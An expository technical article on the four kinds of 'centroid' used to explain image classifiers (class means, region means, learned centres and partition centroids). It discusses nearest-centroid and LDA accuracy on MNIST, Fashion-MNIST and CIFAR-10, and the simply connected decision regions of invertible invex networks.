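# Class and region centroids in input space as explanations of image classifiers

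## Decision regions and the four things called a centroid

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which hold thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell what a network has learned by reading those numbers. A common shortcut is to reduce each class to one central point, a centroid, and display that point as an image. For handwritten digits the result is often a soft but legible 3 or 7, which is easy to mistake for what the network has learned about the digit. Researchers use "centroid" for at least four different quantities, including one that involves no network and another that is not an average of anything that could be photographed.

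### Images as points

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. Listed in a single row, these values are the coordinates of a point. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, called the input space. Distance in this space compares images pixel by pixel, so two images that differ slightly everywhere lie close together, while images of a thin pen stroke and the same stroke moved three pixels to the left can lie far apart. Averaging also works pixel by pixel, so the average of a thousand such images is another list of 784 values and can be displayed as an image.

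Most of the images in this literature come from three datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, split into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image has 784 pixels, with values from 0 for the background to 255 for full ink. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses exactly the same format for 70,000 front-view product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, in ten classes that range from T-shirts and trousers to bags and ankle boots. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, of which six are animals and the others are airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a point with 3,072 coordinates.

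These datasets fill almost none of their input space. With 256 possible values for each of 784 pixels, the number of possible MNIST-sized images has 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. A classifier still labels every one of them, so the meaning of "the average input" that a network labels as a 3 depends on whether the average includes them.

### Regions and their shapes

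For an input x, a network computes a score F_k(x) for each class k, and the classifier f assigns x to the class with the highest score. The decision region of class k is the set of all inputs x with f(x) = k. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines it formally as the set where F_k(x) is strictly greater than every other score, which leaves inputs that tie for the highest score outside all the regions. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every input exactly one class, so the regions fill the input space without overlapping. The decision boundary consists of the surfaces where regions meet.

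The label on an MNIST image records which digit the image shows, regardless of how any network classifies it, whereas a decision region belongs to one particular trained network. A badly written 3 that the network classifies as an 8 has the label 3 but lies in the region of class 8.

How well one point can represent a region depends on the region's shape. Four flat shapes illustrate the relevant properties. A filled disc is convex because the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A horseshoe is not convex, because a line from one tip to the other crosses the gap, but it is connected, because a curve inside it joins any two of its points. It is also simply connected, meaning that it is in one piece and every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A flat ring is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point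 without leaving the ring. Two separate discs form a disconnected set.

The average position of the disc lies inside it, but that of the ring lies in the hole, and that of a deep horseshoe lies in the gap. For the two discs, it can lie in the empty space between them. Only convexity guarantees that a shape contains its average position. Simple connectedness is a much weaker property, and in three or more dimensions it does not even rule out a cavity. The wall of a hollow ball is simply connected, because any loop inside the wall can slide around the cavity and shrink to a point, yet the wall's average position lies in the empty middle.

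In *Input Invex Neural Network*, Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021) value simply connected regions because a person can treat each one as one local area with one class. Ordinary networks do not always produce such regions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) includes a small two-input network in which one class occupies two half-planes separated by a diagonal strip that belongs to the other class.

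A Voronoi diagram divides a space by assigning every point to the nearest of a few marked points, called sites. On a sheet of paper, this produces convex cells with straight walls, each halfway between two sites. The nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an input the class whose mean is closest, divides input space in this way, with the class means as sites. A site always lies in its own cell, but it need not be the average of that cell. If two sites move apart by equal amounts along the line that joins them, the wall between them does not move.

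A network usually compares inputs after its layers have transformed them, rather than as raw pixels. The transformed version h(x) of an input x is a point in another space, the latent space. Cells with straight walls in latent space can correspond to heavily curved regions in input space. The coordinates of latent space are not pixels, so a point there has no picture until somebody finds an input that maps to it.

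### Four centroids and a medoid

The class mean is the most familiar of the four quantities. It is the pixel-by-pixel average of the examples that carry a given label:

m_k = E[x | label k]

Here E is the expected value, or average, and the vertical bar means "given that". In practice, one adds up the training images labelled k and divides by their number. The formula doesn't contain f, so anyone with the dataset can compute m_k before training a network, and it is the same for every network. It does depend on how the images were prepared. LeCun and colleagues put each digit's centre of mass in the middle of the frame, whereas Burges and Cortes had originally centred each digit by its bounding box. The same handwriting gives a somewhat different average under each convention.

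The region mean replaces the label with the classifier's output:

r_k = E[x | f(x) = k], with x drawn from q

The reference distribution q sets how much weight each input receives in the average. The two half-planes in the example above are unbounded, so they have no mean until q is specified. Image regions are bounded because pixel values are, but the mean of a given region still depends on q. If q is the set of test images, r_k is an average of photographs or digits. If q is random noise, r_k is an average of the noise images that the network labels k. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) studies averages of this kind. The region mean r_k matches the region's geometric centroid only when q weights every possible input equally.

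A learned centre, c_k, is a point that training adjusts along with the network's other parameters, so it need not be an average. The model uses it to decide which inputs belong to the region. Roughly, an input goes to class k when h(x) is closer to c_k than to any other centre. A class may have several such centres. Since c_k is usually in latent space, displaying it requires a way back to pixels. An invertible network provides this because its transformation also runs backwards, and the picture is then the single input that the network maps to c_k. Training may put the centre where there are no examples.

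The partition centroid, μ, is the odd one out. Many networks are linear piece by piece: input space divides into a great many small cells, and within each cell every score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of those weights, with one row for each output and one column for each pixel. The partition centroid is the sum of its rows:

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ1, where 1 is a column of ones

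The result has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, but each entry measures how strongly the summed outputs respond to that pixel, not how bright the pixel is, and can be negative. There is one centroid for each linear piece, not one for each class, and a decision region can span many pieces. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) describes the pieces using power diagrams, which generalise Voronoi diagrams by giving each site an extra number that enlarges or shrinks its cell, and calls the sites "centroids". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that, unlike a Voronoi site, a centroid may lie outside its own cell.

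The medoid contrasts with all four. It is the actual example with the smallest total distance to the other examples in its group. A medoid of the 3s is a 3 that some person wrote, with that person's quirks, so it cannot be a blur of many digits or a pattern of noise unless the data already contain one. However, Sapkota and Bhattarai note that replacing a learned centre with the medoid of its region also moves the decision boundary.

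| Quantity | Dependence on the labels | Dependence on the trained classifier | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean m_k | Direct | None | The dataset, and how to crop, scale and centre the images |
| Region mean r_k | Only through training | Direct | The reference distribution q |
| Learned centre c_k | Only through training | Direct: it is a parameter of the model | The type of model, the number of centres, the route back to pixels |
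| Partition centroid μ | Only through training | Direct | The input x at which to compute it, and which layer's outputs to sum |
| Medoid | Direct if the group is a labelled class | Direct if the group is a decision region | The grouping and the measure of distance |

A toy case with two pixels shows how far apart these can be. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, so input space is a square. The network has two scores, F_A = x_1 + x_2 and F_B = 1, so it assigns class A to every image whose pixels sum to more than 1, which is the upper-right triangle of the square. The dataset has three examples of class A, at (1.0, 0.8), (0.8, 1.0) and (0.9, 0.6).

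The class mean is (0.9, 0.8), which is not one of the three examples. The medoid is the example (1.0, 0.8). The region mean under uniform noise is (0.67, 0.67), the balance point of the triangle. Noise concentrated near mid-grey would move it towards (0.5, 0.5). This network has no learned centres, but a nearest-centre model with c_A at (0.9, 0.9) and c_B at (0.1, 0.1) divides the square in the same way. So does one with centres at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), or at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which are not valid images.

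The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the partition centroid μ is (1, 1) everywhere in the square, in the regions of both class A and class B. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every image's class unchanged but moves μ to (10, 10), far outside the square.

### "What the network thinks a 3 is"

Suppose someone shows a blurry but recognisable digit and says, "this is what the network thinks a 3 is." If the picture is a class mean, the claim is wrong, because the picture does not depend on the network. If it is a region mean, the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the set of inputs from which the average 3 was computed. The claim is better supported for a learned centre, since the model does measure distances from that point, though the toy case shows that quite different centres can produce the same decisions. A partition centroid describes the network's sensitivity near one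 input, so calling it a typical 3 confuses a set of weights with an example. A caption that reads only "centroid of class 3" does not tell the reader which of the four is shown.

Such a picture raises two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether a readable image at the centre of a class shows that the class forms a single compact group in input space, with its members closer to their own centre than to the centres of other classes. People who find the pictures reassuring often have this hypothesis, simple clustered structure, in mind. It is a claim about the images and their labels, so one can test it without a neural network.

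The other question is whether the picture shows how this particular network classifies inputs, including inputs unlike any in the dataset. One test is to imagine keeping the same images but replacing the network with one that makes different decisions. If the picture would stay the same, it carries no information about the network. A change would mean that it carries some, but the change might come from the decisions themselves or from features such as the scale of the scores or the placement of the centres, which can vary without changing any decision.

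## The mean image of a class

The class mean m_k is the easiest of the four centroids to compute and the most likely to look like a digit or a garment. The class means also define a nearest-centroid classifier, whose errors show how much of a class a single average image can represent.

### A linear classifier whose weights are pictures

The nearest-centroid classifier gives an input x the class whose mean has the smallest squared distance ‖x − m_k‖², which is the sum over all pixels of the squared differences. Expanding the square gives:

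‖x − m_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 m_k·x + ‖m_k‖²

The dot product m_k·x multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which mean is nearest. Dropping it, halving the rest and reversing the sign leaves a score to maximise:

s_k(x) = m_k·x − ½‖m_k‖²

This is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the rule is a linear classifier. Its weights for class k are the pixel values of that class's mean image. A network with no hidden layers could have exactly these weights, in which case displaying the class means would also display the network's weights.

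Without the constant, an image with ink in many places would tend to score too highly for class 0, because the average 0 contains a lot of ink and the average 1 contains little. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces the rule without the constant, as the dot product m_k·x, which agrees with the nearest-mean rule only if ‖m_k‖ is the same for every class. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a dot product, but first shifts and scales each image so that its pixels have mean zero and mean square one. It then subtracts the average of all training images, m̄, from each class mean.

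Subtracting m̄ from the weights of every class changes the picture without changing any decision. Decisions depend only on the differences between scores, and adding the same image to every class's weights changes all the scores for an input by the same amount. For the digit 3, the weights m_k look like a blurred 3, while the weights m_k − m̄ look like a map of where 3s have more or less ink than the average digit, with negative values in many places. If the constants stay the same, both sets of weights classify every input identically, as do infinitely many others. So even for the one classifier that uses mean images as weights, the mean image is only one of many pictures that fit its decisions.

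### When the nearest mean is the best guess

Suppose that each image of class k is the mean image m_k plus Gaussian noise with the same spread σ in every direction. The probability density of x within the class is then proportional to exp(−‖x − m_k‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the distance from x to the mean. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class for x is the one with the nearest mean, and no rule makes fewer errors on average than choosing that class.

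This result holds only if the classes are equally common, are Gaussian, and share a spherical covariance matrix. A covariance matrix Σ records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. It is spherical if all pixels vary equally and no two vary together.

Image datasets come close to meeting the condition of equal class frequencies. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 training images in each class. MNIST is slightly uneven. Tahmassebpur and colleagues use a class-balanced version with 54,210 of the 60,000 training digits, or 5,421 per class, which suggests that the rarest digit is about 10% less common than the average one. Unequal frequencies add σ² log π_k to each score, where π_k is the share of class k, and a 10% difference barely moves the boundaries.

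The other three conditions fail badly. The corner pixels of an MNIST image are almost always blank, while those near the centre range from blank to full ink, so pixels do not vary equally. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same stroke, so they do not vary independently. Classes also differ in how much they vary: most 1s are a single stroke at some slant, whereas some 2s have a loop at the bottom and others do not. The values are not Gaussian either, since most MNIST pixels are either blank or close to full ink.

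Gaussian naive Bayes, a standard textbook classifier, is more flexible than the nearest-centroid rule but can be less accurate. It gives each pixel its own mean and variance in each class, but still treats the pixels as independent. In the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues published with Fashion-MNIST, it scored about 52% on MNIST and 51.1% on Fashion-MNIST, well below the nearest-centroid figures given later. This is probably because a pixel that is almost always blank in a class gets a tiny variance there, so one stray mark counts as overwhelming evidence against that class. The independence assumption makes this worse, because neighbouring pixels on the same mark each count as separate evidence.

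### Why a good classifier can rely on a pixel whose mean never changes

Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, also assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, but it lets that matrix take any form. For two equally common classes, it replaces the difference between the mean images with

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

as the weights of the classifier. A case with two pixels shows how much the factor Σ⁻¹ can matter.

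Let class 0 have mean (0, 0) and class 1 have mean (2, 0), with pixel values measured from a baseline so they can be negative. Within each class, both pixels have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is brighter than average, the other usually is too. The two mean images differ only at pixel 1.

The nearest-centroid rule puts its boundary halfway between the means, at x₁ = 1, and does not use pixel 2. The boundary is one standard deviation from each mean, so the rule misclassifies about 15.9% of inputs.

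For LDA, Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and w is proportional to (1, −0.9). The score x₁ − 0.9x₂ has the same two means as before, 0 and 2. Its variance within each class is 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so its standard deviation is 0.44. A boundary at 1 is 2.29 standard deviations from each mean, so the error falls to about 1.1%.

Pixel 2 helps because it measures the lighting. If both pixels brighten and darken with the lighting but only pixel 1 also responds to the class, subtracting most of pixel 2 from pixel 1 cancels most of the lighting's effect. For example, the nearest-centroid rule assigns an image with values (1.5, 1.5) to class 1 because x₁ is greater than 1. LDA calculates 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15 and assigns the image to class 0. Pixel 2 is as bright as pixel 1, so strong light probably explains the brightness of pixel 1.

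The weight on pixel 2 depends entirely on the correlation ρ, because the weights are proportional to (1, −ρ). At ρ = 0 the weight on pixel 2 is zero and the error returns to 15.9%, and at ρ = 0.5 the error is 12.4%. At ρ = −0.9 the weight on pixel 2 is positive and the error is again 1.1%. The mean images are the same in all of these cases, so nobody could tell from them whether a good classifier counts pixel 2 for class 1, counts it against class 1, or ignores it.

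A pixel can also differ strongly between the mean images and get no weight in the best linear classifier. If the mean of class 1 is (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 0) and the correlation is 0.9, then w is (2, 0). Pixel 2 gets no weight because the difference in its mean is exactly what one would predict from pixel 1.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made the general argument in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists had trained linear classifiers to decode mental states from brain recordings, and they often took large weights to show where in the brain the relevant activity occurred. Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. A sensor that picks up only noise can have a large weight in the filter because it helps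 cancel noise in other sensors, even though its value in the pattern is zero.

For a linear classifier with a single output, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data recovers the pattern, up to a scale factor. In the two-pixel case, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points in the same direction as the difference between the means. The class-mean difference is therefore a pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. It shows which pixels are brighter on average in one class than in the other, but it does not show the weights that a good classifier applies.

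The same correction appears in least-squares classifiers, which choose their weights to minimise the squared difference between the output and a target of +1 or −1. *Making ordinary least squares linear classifiers more robust* (Ayeni, 2018) gives the solution as the inverse of a matrix of summed pixel products, multiplied by the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If the two classes are the same size, that sum is a multiple of m₁ − m₀. The labels then affect the solution only through the class means, but the inverse matrix can still change the resulting picture completely.

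*Class Mean Vectors, Self-Monitoring and Self learning for Neural Classifiers* (Wong, 2019) compares weights with and without this inverse matrix on 3,000 samples from CIFAR-10. Weights proportional to the class means gave an accuracy of 46.4%, and applying the matrix raised it to 70%. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reached 66.1% after 400 steps. The inputs have 400 coordinates rather than the 3,072 of a raw CIFAR-10 image, so these figures do not describe raw pixels. Wong mentions no separate test set, and with so few samples, some of the gain may come from overfitting.

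To gain its advantage, LDA has to estimate Σ, which has 307,720 distinct entries for the 784 pixels of MNIST and more than 4.7 million for CIFAR-10. Pixels that never vary in the training images also make the estimated matrix impossible to invert. In practice, analysts pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix or add a small constant to its diagonal. Class means need only one number per pixel for each class, so they can be safer when there are few examples.

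### Two clusters in one class

LDA still starts from the difference between the class means, so it cannot help when that difference is zero. The standard example is the XOR ("exclusive or") arrangement. Class A has two tight clusters of two-pixel images, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has two more, centred at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two pixels of an image match in class A and differ in class B.

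If the clusters are equally large, both class means are (0, 0). Every input is then equally far from both means, so the nearest-centroid rule does no better than chance. LDA doesn't help, because it multiplies the difference between the means by Σ⁻¹, and that difference is zero. In a finite sample, the two averages will differ slightly by chance, so the nearest-centroid rule will have a boundary, but it will be a line in an arbitrary direction passing close to the origin. Such a line leaves about half of each class on either side, so accuracy stays near 50%.

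XOR data are clustered, but they lack simple clustered structure because each class forms two groups instead of one. If each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.3 around its cluster's centre, a simple rule with two centres for each class misclassifies fewer than one input in a thousand. Yet the two class means, displayed as images, would be identical patches of mid-grey, and someone who saw only those patches might conclude that nothing distinguishes the classes.

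Real classes are less extreme but often have several common forms, such as 7s with and without a crossbar. *Tree networks of real-world data* (2024), which uses subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, states that a single centroid generally cannot represent a class in such datasets, because each class contains several dense groups. The paper makes this claim when introducing the data and does not measure it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, make a similar criticism of classifiers with only one weight vector per class. Their network groups the training examples of each class into several clusters and gives an input the class of the nearest cluster centre. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.23 to 0.24 percentage points over the usual final layer with the same architectures. The network measures distances between learned features,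 so the result is only weak evidence about clusters of pixels.

Skeptric's *Fashion MNIST with Prototype Methods* (2022), a programming notebook on a personal blog, reports a small test on raw pixels. The average sandal image is very blurred and hard to tell from a sneaker. Replacing it with three sandal centres raised the overall accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule from 68.3% to 68.5%, or 27 more correct images out of 12,000. The variety of sandals was evidently not the main difficulty, although the test kept a single centre for each of the other nine classes.

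### Accuracy on raw pixels

The accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule is the share of new images that lie closer to the mean of their own class than to the mean of any other class. With ten classes, guessing would give about 10%.

Prabhu and colleagues reproduce figures of 82.0% on MNIST and 27.7% on CIFAR-10 from earlier work by Zając and colleagues. The comparison comes from research on continual learning, in which a model sees the classes one after another and may forget the old ones. This setting does not disadvantage the nearest-centroid rule, since the average of a class does not depend on the order in which the images arrive. The results also did not vary between runs, as one would expect if the means were computed directly from the pixels, without a randomly initialised network.

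Published nearest-centroid figures for Fashion-MNIST are harder to find. Xiao and colleagues tested many methods from a standard software library, but not this one. Skeptric's 68.3% is the accuracy on 12,000 images held back from the training set, not on the official test set. Accuracy on the images used to compute the averages was almost the same, at 68.5%, so the official test figure is probably close. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, which Skeptric has published. Trousers were the easiest class and shirts the hardest.

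| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 82.0% | 68.3% (held-back training images) | 27.7% |
| Class means with a shared covariance matrix (LDA) | 88.0% | – | 41.4% |
| Linear support-vector classifier | 91–92% | 83.6% | – |
| Small or briefly trained network | 98.3% | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| Strong network | above 99.7% | about 96% | 99.5% |

The LDA figures also come from the comparison that Prabhu and colleagues reproduce, as do the figures of 98.3% and 74.2% for networks trained for only one pass through the training images. The results for the support-vector classifier, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between classes, and for a small network on Fashion-MNIST are from Xiao and colleagues, who also cite the MNIST results above 99.7%. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) reports about 96% on Fashion-MNIST.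 The 99.5% on CIFAR-10 is from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), whose network was first trained on about 300 million other images.

On MNIST, about four digits in five are closest to the mean image of their own class. That is a strong result for a rule as crude as choosing the class with the nearest mean, and it partly explains why average digits look convincing. On CIFAR-10, 72% of photographs are closer to the mean of a wrong class than to their own. The rule is still much more accurate than guessing, probably because colours and backgrounds differ between classes. An average airplane picture, for example, has more sky in it than an average frog picture.

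Comparing the rows helps to locate the weakness of the rule. LDA uses the same class means and adds only the covariance matrix, which is worth 6 percentage points on MNIST and almost 14 on CIFAR-10. The assumption that pixels vary equally and independently therefore costs a good deal on both datasets. The support-vector classifier is linear too and also has one weight vector per class, but it does not have to build that vector from the class mean, and on MNIST it gains at least another 3 points. (Ayeni got only 85.77% on MNIST from least squares, so the choice of method for finding linear weights matters as well.)

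Averaging the images is a bigger problem than using pixel distance, at least on Fashion-MNIST. A nearest-neighbour classifier measures the same distance, but it compares an input with individual training images and takes a vote among the closest ones. Xiao and colleagues report 85.2% accuracy for this method with five neighbours, nearly 17 points above the nearest-centroid figure. Replacing the 6,000 examples of each class with their average therefore lowers accuracy by roughly that much.

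Prabhu and colleagues found that a nearest-mean rule can do much better in a different space. They passed the pixels through a fixed, untrained set of random wave-like functions, then applied the rule to the transformed images with a correction for covariance. This method scored 98.3% on MNIST, the same as the network after one pass, and 55.6% on CIFAR-10.

The random functions φ(x) make the dot product of two transformed images approximately exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). This similarity is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. Before the covariance correction, the score of a class is therefore roughly the average similarity between the input and every training image in the class. This works even for XOR. With γ = 1, an input at (1, 1) has an average similarity of 0.50 to the two cluster centres of class A and 0.02 to those of class B. The class mean now retains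 information about several clusters, which improves accuracy, but it is a list of tens of thousands of wave values, and in general no image corresponds to it.

### Shrunken centroids and features that line up

Class means have had some of their best results outside image recognition. *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression* (Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) used them to diagnose tumours from the activity of genes. Each tumour sample is a point with one coordinate per gene. There were 2,308 genes and only 63 training samples, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, which would have 2.7 million distinct entries. The small sample also causes problems for ordinary class means, because thousands of irrelevant genes will differ slightly between the class averages by chance, and these differences add up.

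Nearest shrunken centroids removes most of them. For each gene i and class k, the method first measures how far the class mean m_ik is from the overall mean m_i, relative to the noise:

d_ik = (m_ik − m_i) / (a_k (s_i + s₀))

Here s_i is the standard deviation of gene i within the classes, s₀ is a small constant that stops genes with very little variation from dominating, and a_k adjusts for the number of samples in the class. The method then moves every d_ik towards zero by a fixed amount Δ, and sets it to zero if it would cross over:

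d′_ik = sign(d_ik) · max(|d_ik| − Δ, 0)

With Δ = 2, a value of 3.1 becomes 1.1, −2.6 becomes −0.6, and −1.4 becomes 0. Converting d′_ik back to the original scale gives the shrunken centroid, m′_ik = m_i + a_k (s_i + s₀) d′_ik. The method assigns a new sample to the class with the nearest shrunken centroid. To measure distance, it divides the difference for each gene by s_i + s₀, and it also adjusts for how common each class is. A gene whose d′_ik is zero in every class has the same value in all the centroids, so it doesn't affect the classification. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the rule on training samples left out of the fit, guides the choice of Δ.

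The samples came from four kinds of childhood cancer that are hard to tell apart under a microscope. With Δ = 4.34, only 43 of the 2,308 genes remained, and the rule correctly classified all 20 test tumours of these four kinds. An earlier neural-network analysis of the same data used 96 genes. With only 20 test tumours, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of several per cent. The short list of genes may be more useful than the test score, since researchers can study 43 genes individually.

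Like the nearest-centroid rule, this method ignores correlations between features, so the argument about filters and patterns also applies to it. The method may drop a gene because its average does not differ between the cancers, even though that gene would have helped to cancel noise in another. The 43 genes are those whose average activity differs clearly between the classes, which is not quite the same as the best set for telling the classes apart.

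These centroids are informative because each coordinate measures the same gene in every patient. Its average over a class is therefore the typical activity of that gene in that cancer, which a biologist can interpret. A pixel's meaning varies between images. The pixel in row 10, column 12 may fall on the crossbar of one 7 and beside the crossbar of another, so its average mixes different parts of the digit. This is one source of the blur in mean images.

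Preparing a dataset can partly align its images, as centring the MNIST digits does. Xiao and colleagues trimmed the empty edges from each product photograph, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels and centred the result in the frame, so a given pixel usually falls on roughly the same part of a pair of trousers. In CIFAR-10 photographs, the subjects vary in position, size and angle, and the backgrounds vary too. Nearest-centroid accuracy is lowest on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if alignment matters. However, the datasets also differ in colour, background and the variety of objects within each class, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from alignment.

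## Centres that a network learns and maps back to pixels

A class mean computed from transformed images usually can't be mapped back to an image, as with the random wave functions that Prabhu and colleagues used. Sapkota and Bhattarai built their classifiers on invertible networks, so every learned centre can be mapped back to an image. They call the design an Input Invex Neural Network.

### From an image to a centre and back

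An ordinary classifier discards information. It may turn 784 pixels into ten scores, and many different images share the same ten scores. An invertible network has to keep as many coordinates as it receives. Sapkota and Bhattarai mostly used invertible residual layers, each of which adds a correction to its input:

y = x + g(x)

Here g is a small network whose weights are kept small enough that g(x) always changes by less than x does. To recover x from y, one starts with the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x). With a single coordinate, g(x) = 0.5 sin x and y = 2, the guesses are 2, 1.545, 1.500 and then 1.501, where they stay. The full network shrinks an image without losing information, because it rearranges each block of four pixels into four separate channels instead of merging neighbouring pixels as many networks do.

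The simplest classifier of this kind then needs only a point c in latent space and a radius r. If h is the whole invertible network, an image x belongs to the class when

‖h(x) − c‖ < r

The distance to c, plotted over latent space, forms a cone with its tip at c. Training adjusts h and the cone together until images of the class fall inside the radius and other images fall outside it. Running the network backwards from c gives the learned centre in input space, h⁻¹(c), whose 784 pixel values can be displayed as an image.

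### What an invex function guarantees

The distance ‖h(x) − c‖, taken as a function of the image x, is an example of an invex function. A differentiable function f is invex if some vector-valued function η satisfies, for every pair of inputs,

f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ η(x₁, x₂) · ∇f(x₂)

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes of f in each direction. If the gradient at x₂ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so no other input has a lower value than x₂. Every flat point of an invex function is therefore a global minimum. The converse also holds, because wherever the gradient is not zero one can choose η large enough to satisfy the inequality. Convex functions are the special case η = x₁ − x₂. (The cone has a sharp tip instead of a flat point, which makes no difference here.)

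Sapkota and Bhattarai state that the inputs at which an invex function stays below a threshold always form a simply connected region. That is too strong. The function

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + (x²y − x − 1)²

has exactly two flat points, at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and its value at both is 0, the lowest possible. It is invex, yet it equals at least 2 everywhere on the line x = 0, so for any threshold between 0 and 2 the region below it has separate parts on the two sides of that line.

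The guarantee does hold for a single cone behind an invertible network, for a more direct reason. The region is a ball in latent space, and the network can bend that ball but cannot tear it or put a hole through it. We can map any loop of images in the region into the ball, shrink it there to the point c, and map every stage of the shrinking back to input space. This shrinks the original loop to h⁻¹(c) without leaving the region.

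This argument applies to all lists of 784 numbers, including those with negative brightness. A bent ball can leave the range of valid pixel values and re-enter it elsewhere, so the valid images inside it may still form separate pieces. The centre may also fall outside that range.

The paper contains an earlier construction that needs no inverse. It makes the centre x* a list of pixel values from the start and trains an ordinary network g so that

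∇g(x) · (x − x*) > 0

at every input other than x*. The score then rises along every straight line leading away from x*, so the region below a threshold consists of straight spokes from the centre. Such a region is simply connected, but it cannot wind around another class. On two interlocking spirals of two-pixel inputs, this network reached 96.25% accuracy, while the version with an invertible network and a cone reached 100%.

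Training only penalises violations of the inequality, so it cannot ensure that none remain. Sapkota and Bhattarai checked the inequality on the 70,000 MNIST images and a million random points. Their convolutional classifier of the digit 8 satisfied it at all the images but at only 6.5421% of images and random points combined. The images alone make up that percentage, so the classifier evidently satisfied it at none of the random points, or almost none. A region can therefore satisfy the inequality wherever there are data and violate it almost everywhere else. The convolutional classifier of the digit 4 satisfied it at 10.0613% of the combined points. The other eight classifiers in that set satisfied it at more than 96%, and every Fashion-MNIST classifier did so at more than 98%.

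### Several classes

One cone separates one class from everything else. For ten digits, the one-vs-all approach trains ten classifiers, each with its own network and cone, and gives an image the class with the highest score. Each classifier's own region is simply connected, but the regions that result from choosing the highest score need not be.

Two classes and two pixels are enough to show this. Let the scores be

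F_A = −0.5 √(x₁² + x₂²) and F_B = 1 − √((2x₁)² + (0.1x₂)²)

Each score falls steadily from a peak at (0, 0), so the inputs where a given score exceeds a threshold form a filled disc or ellipse. At (2, 0) the scores are −1 and −3, so class A has the higher score, and by symmetry it also does at (−2, 0). But F_B falls so slowly along the line x₁ = 0 that class B has the higher score everywhere on it. The region of class A therefore consists of two separate pieces. The centre of class A, at (0, 0), is in neither piece, because the scores there are 0 and 1 and the combined classifier assigns it to class B. A picture of a one-vs-all centre thus shows the input that one of the ten classifiers scores highest, but the combined classifier may assign that input to another class.

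The second design avoids this problem by sharing one invertible network among all the classes. It places many centres in the latent space and assigns each image to the nearest one. With plain distances, the latent regions are Voronoi cells, which are convex. The loop argument works for any convex cell, so every region in input space is again simply connected. Each region is assigned a class, and several regions can share one, so a class that occurs in separate clusters can have a region for each. During training, the classifier blends the predictions of nearby regions to give smooth gradients. Sapkota and Bhattarai also report accuracies with each image assigned only to its nearest centre, because only these hard assignments give regions with the properties described above.

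### Digits, garments and photographs

Sapkota and Bhattarai show ten one-vs-all centres for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, obtained by running an invertible network backwards from the tip of each cone. They present these centres as a way to see where in input space a classifier concentrates. The networks used to produce the pictures are not the ones in their main accuracy tables, so the accuracy of the classifier behind each picture is unclear.

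The experiments with invertible one-vs-all classifiers also used mixup, a training method that blends pairs of training images pixel by pixel. A network trained on thousands of blended digits has learned how to handle blends, so if a centre looked like a soft average of several digits, mixup might be part of the reason.

The reported accuracies do not show whether making the one-vs-all regions simply connected lowers accuracy. For the non-convolutional networks on MNIST, the paper's summary gives 97.61% for the penalty method, 97.49% for the cone with an invertible network, and 97.09% for ordinary networks. Its class-by-class results for the same experiment end at 97.09%, 97.25% and 97.67%, with ordinary networks highest instead of lowest. All these figures are within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so the methods appear to perform about equally well on this dataset.

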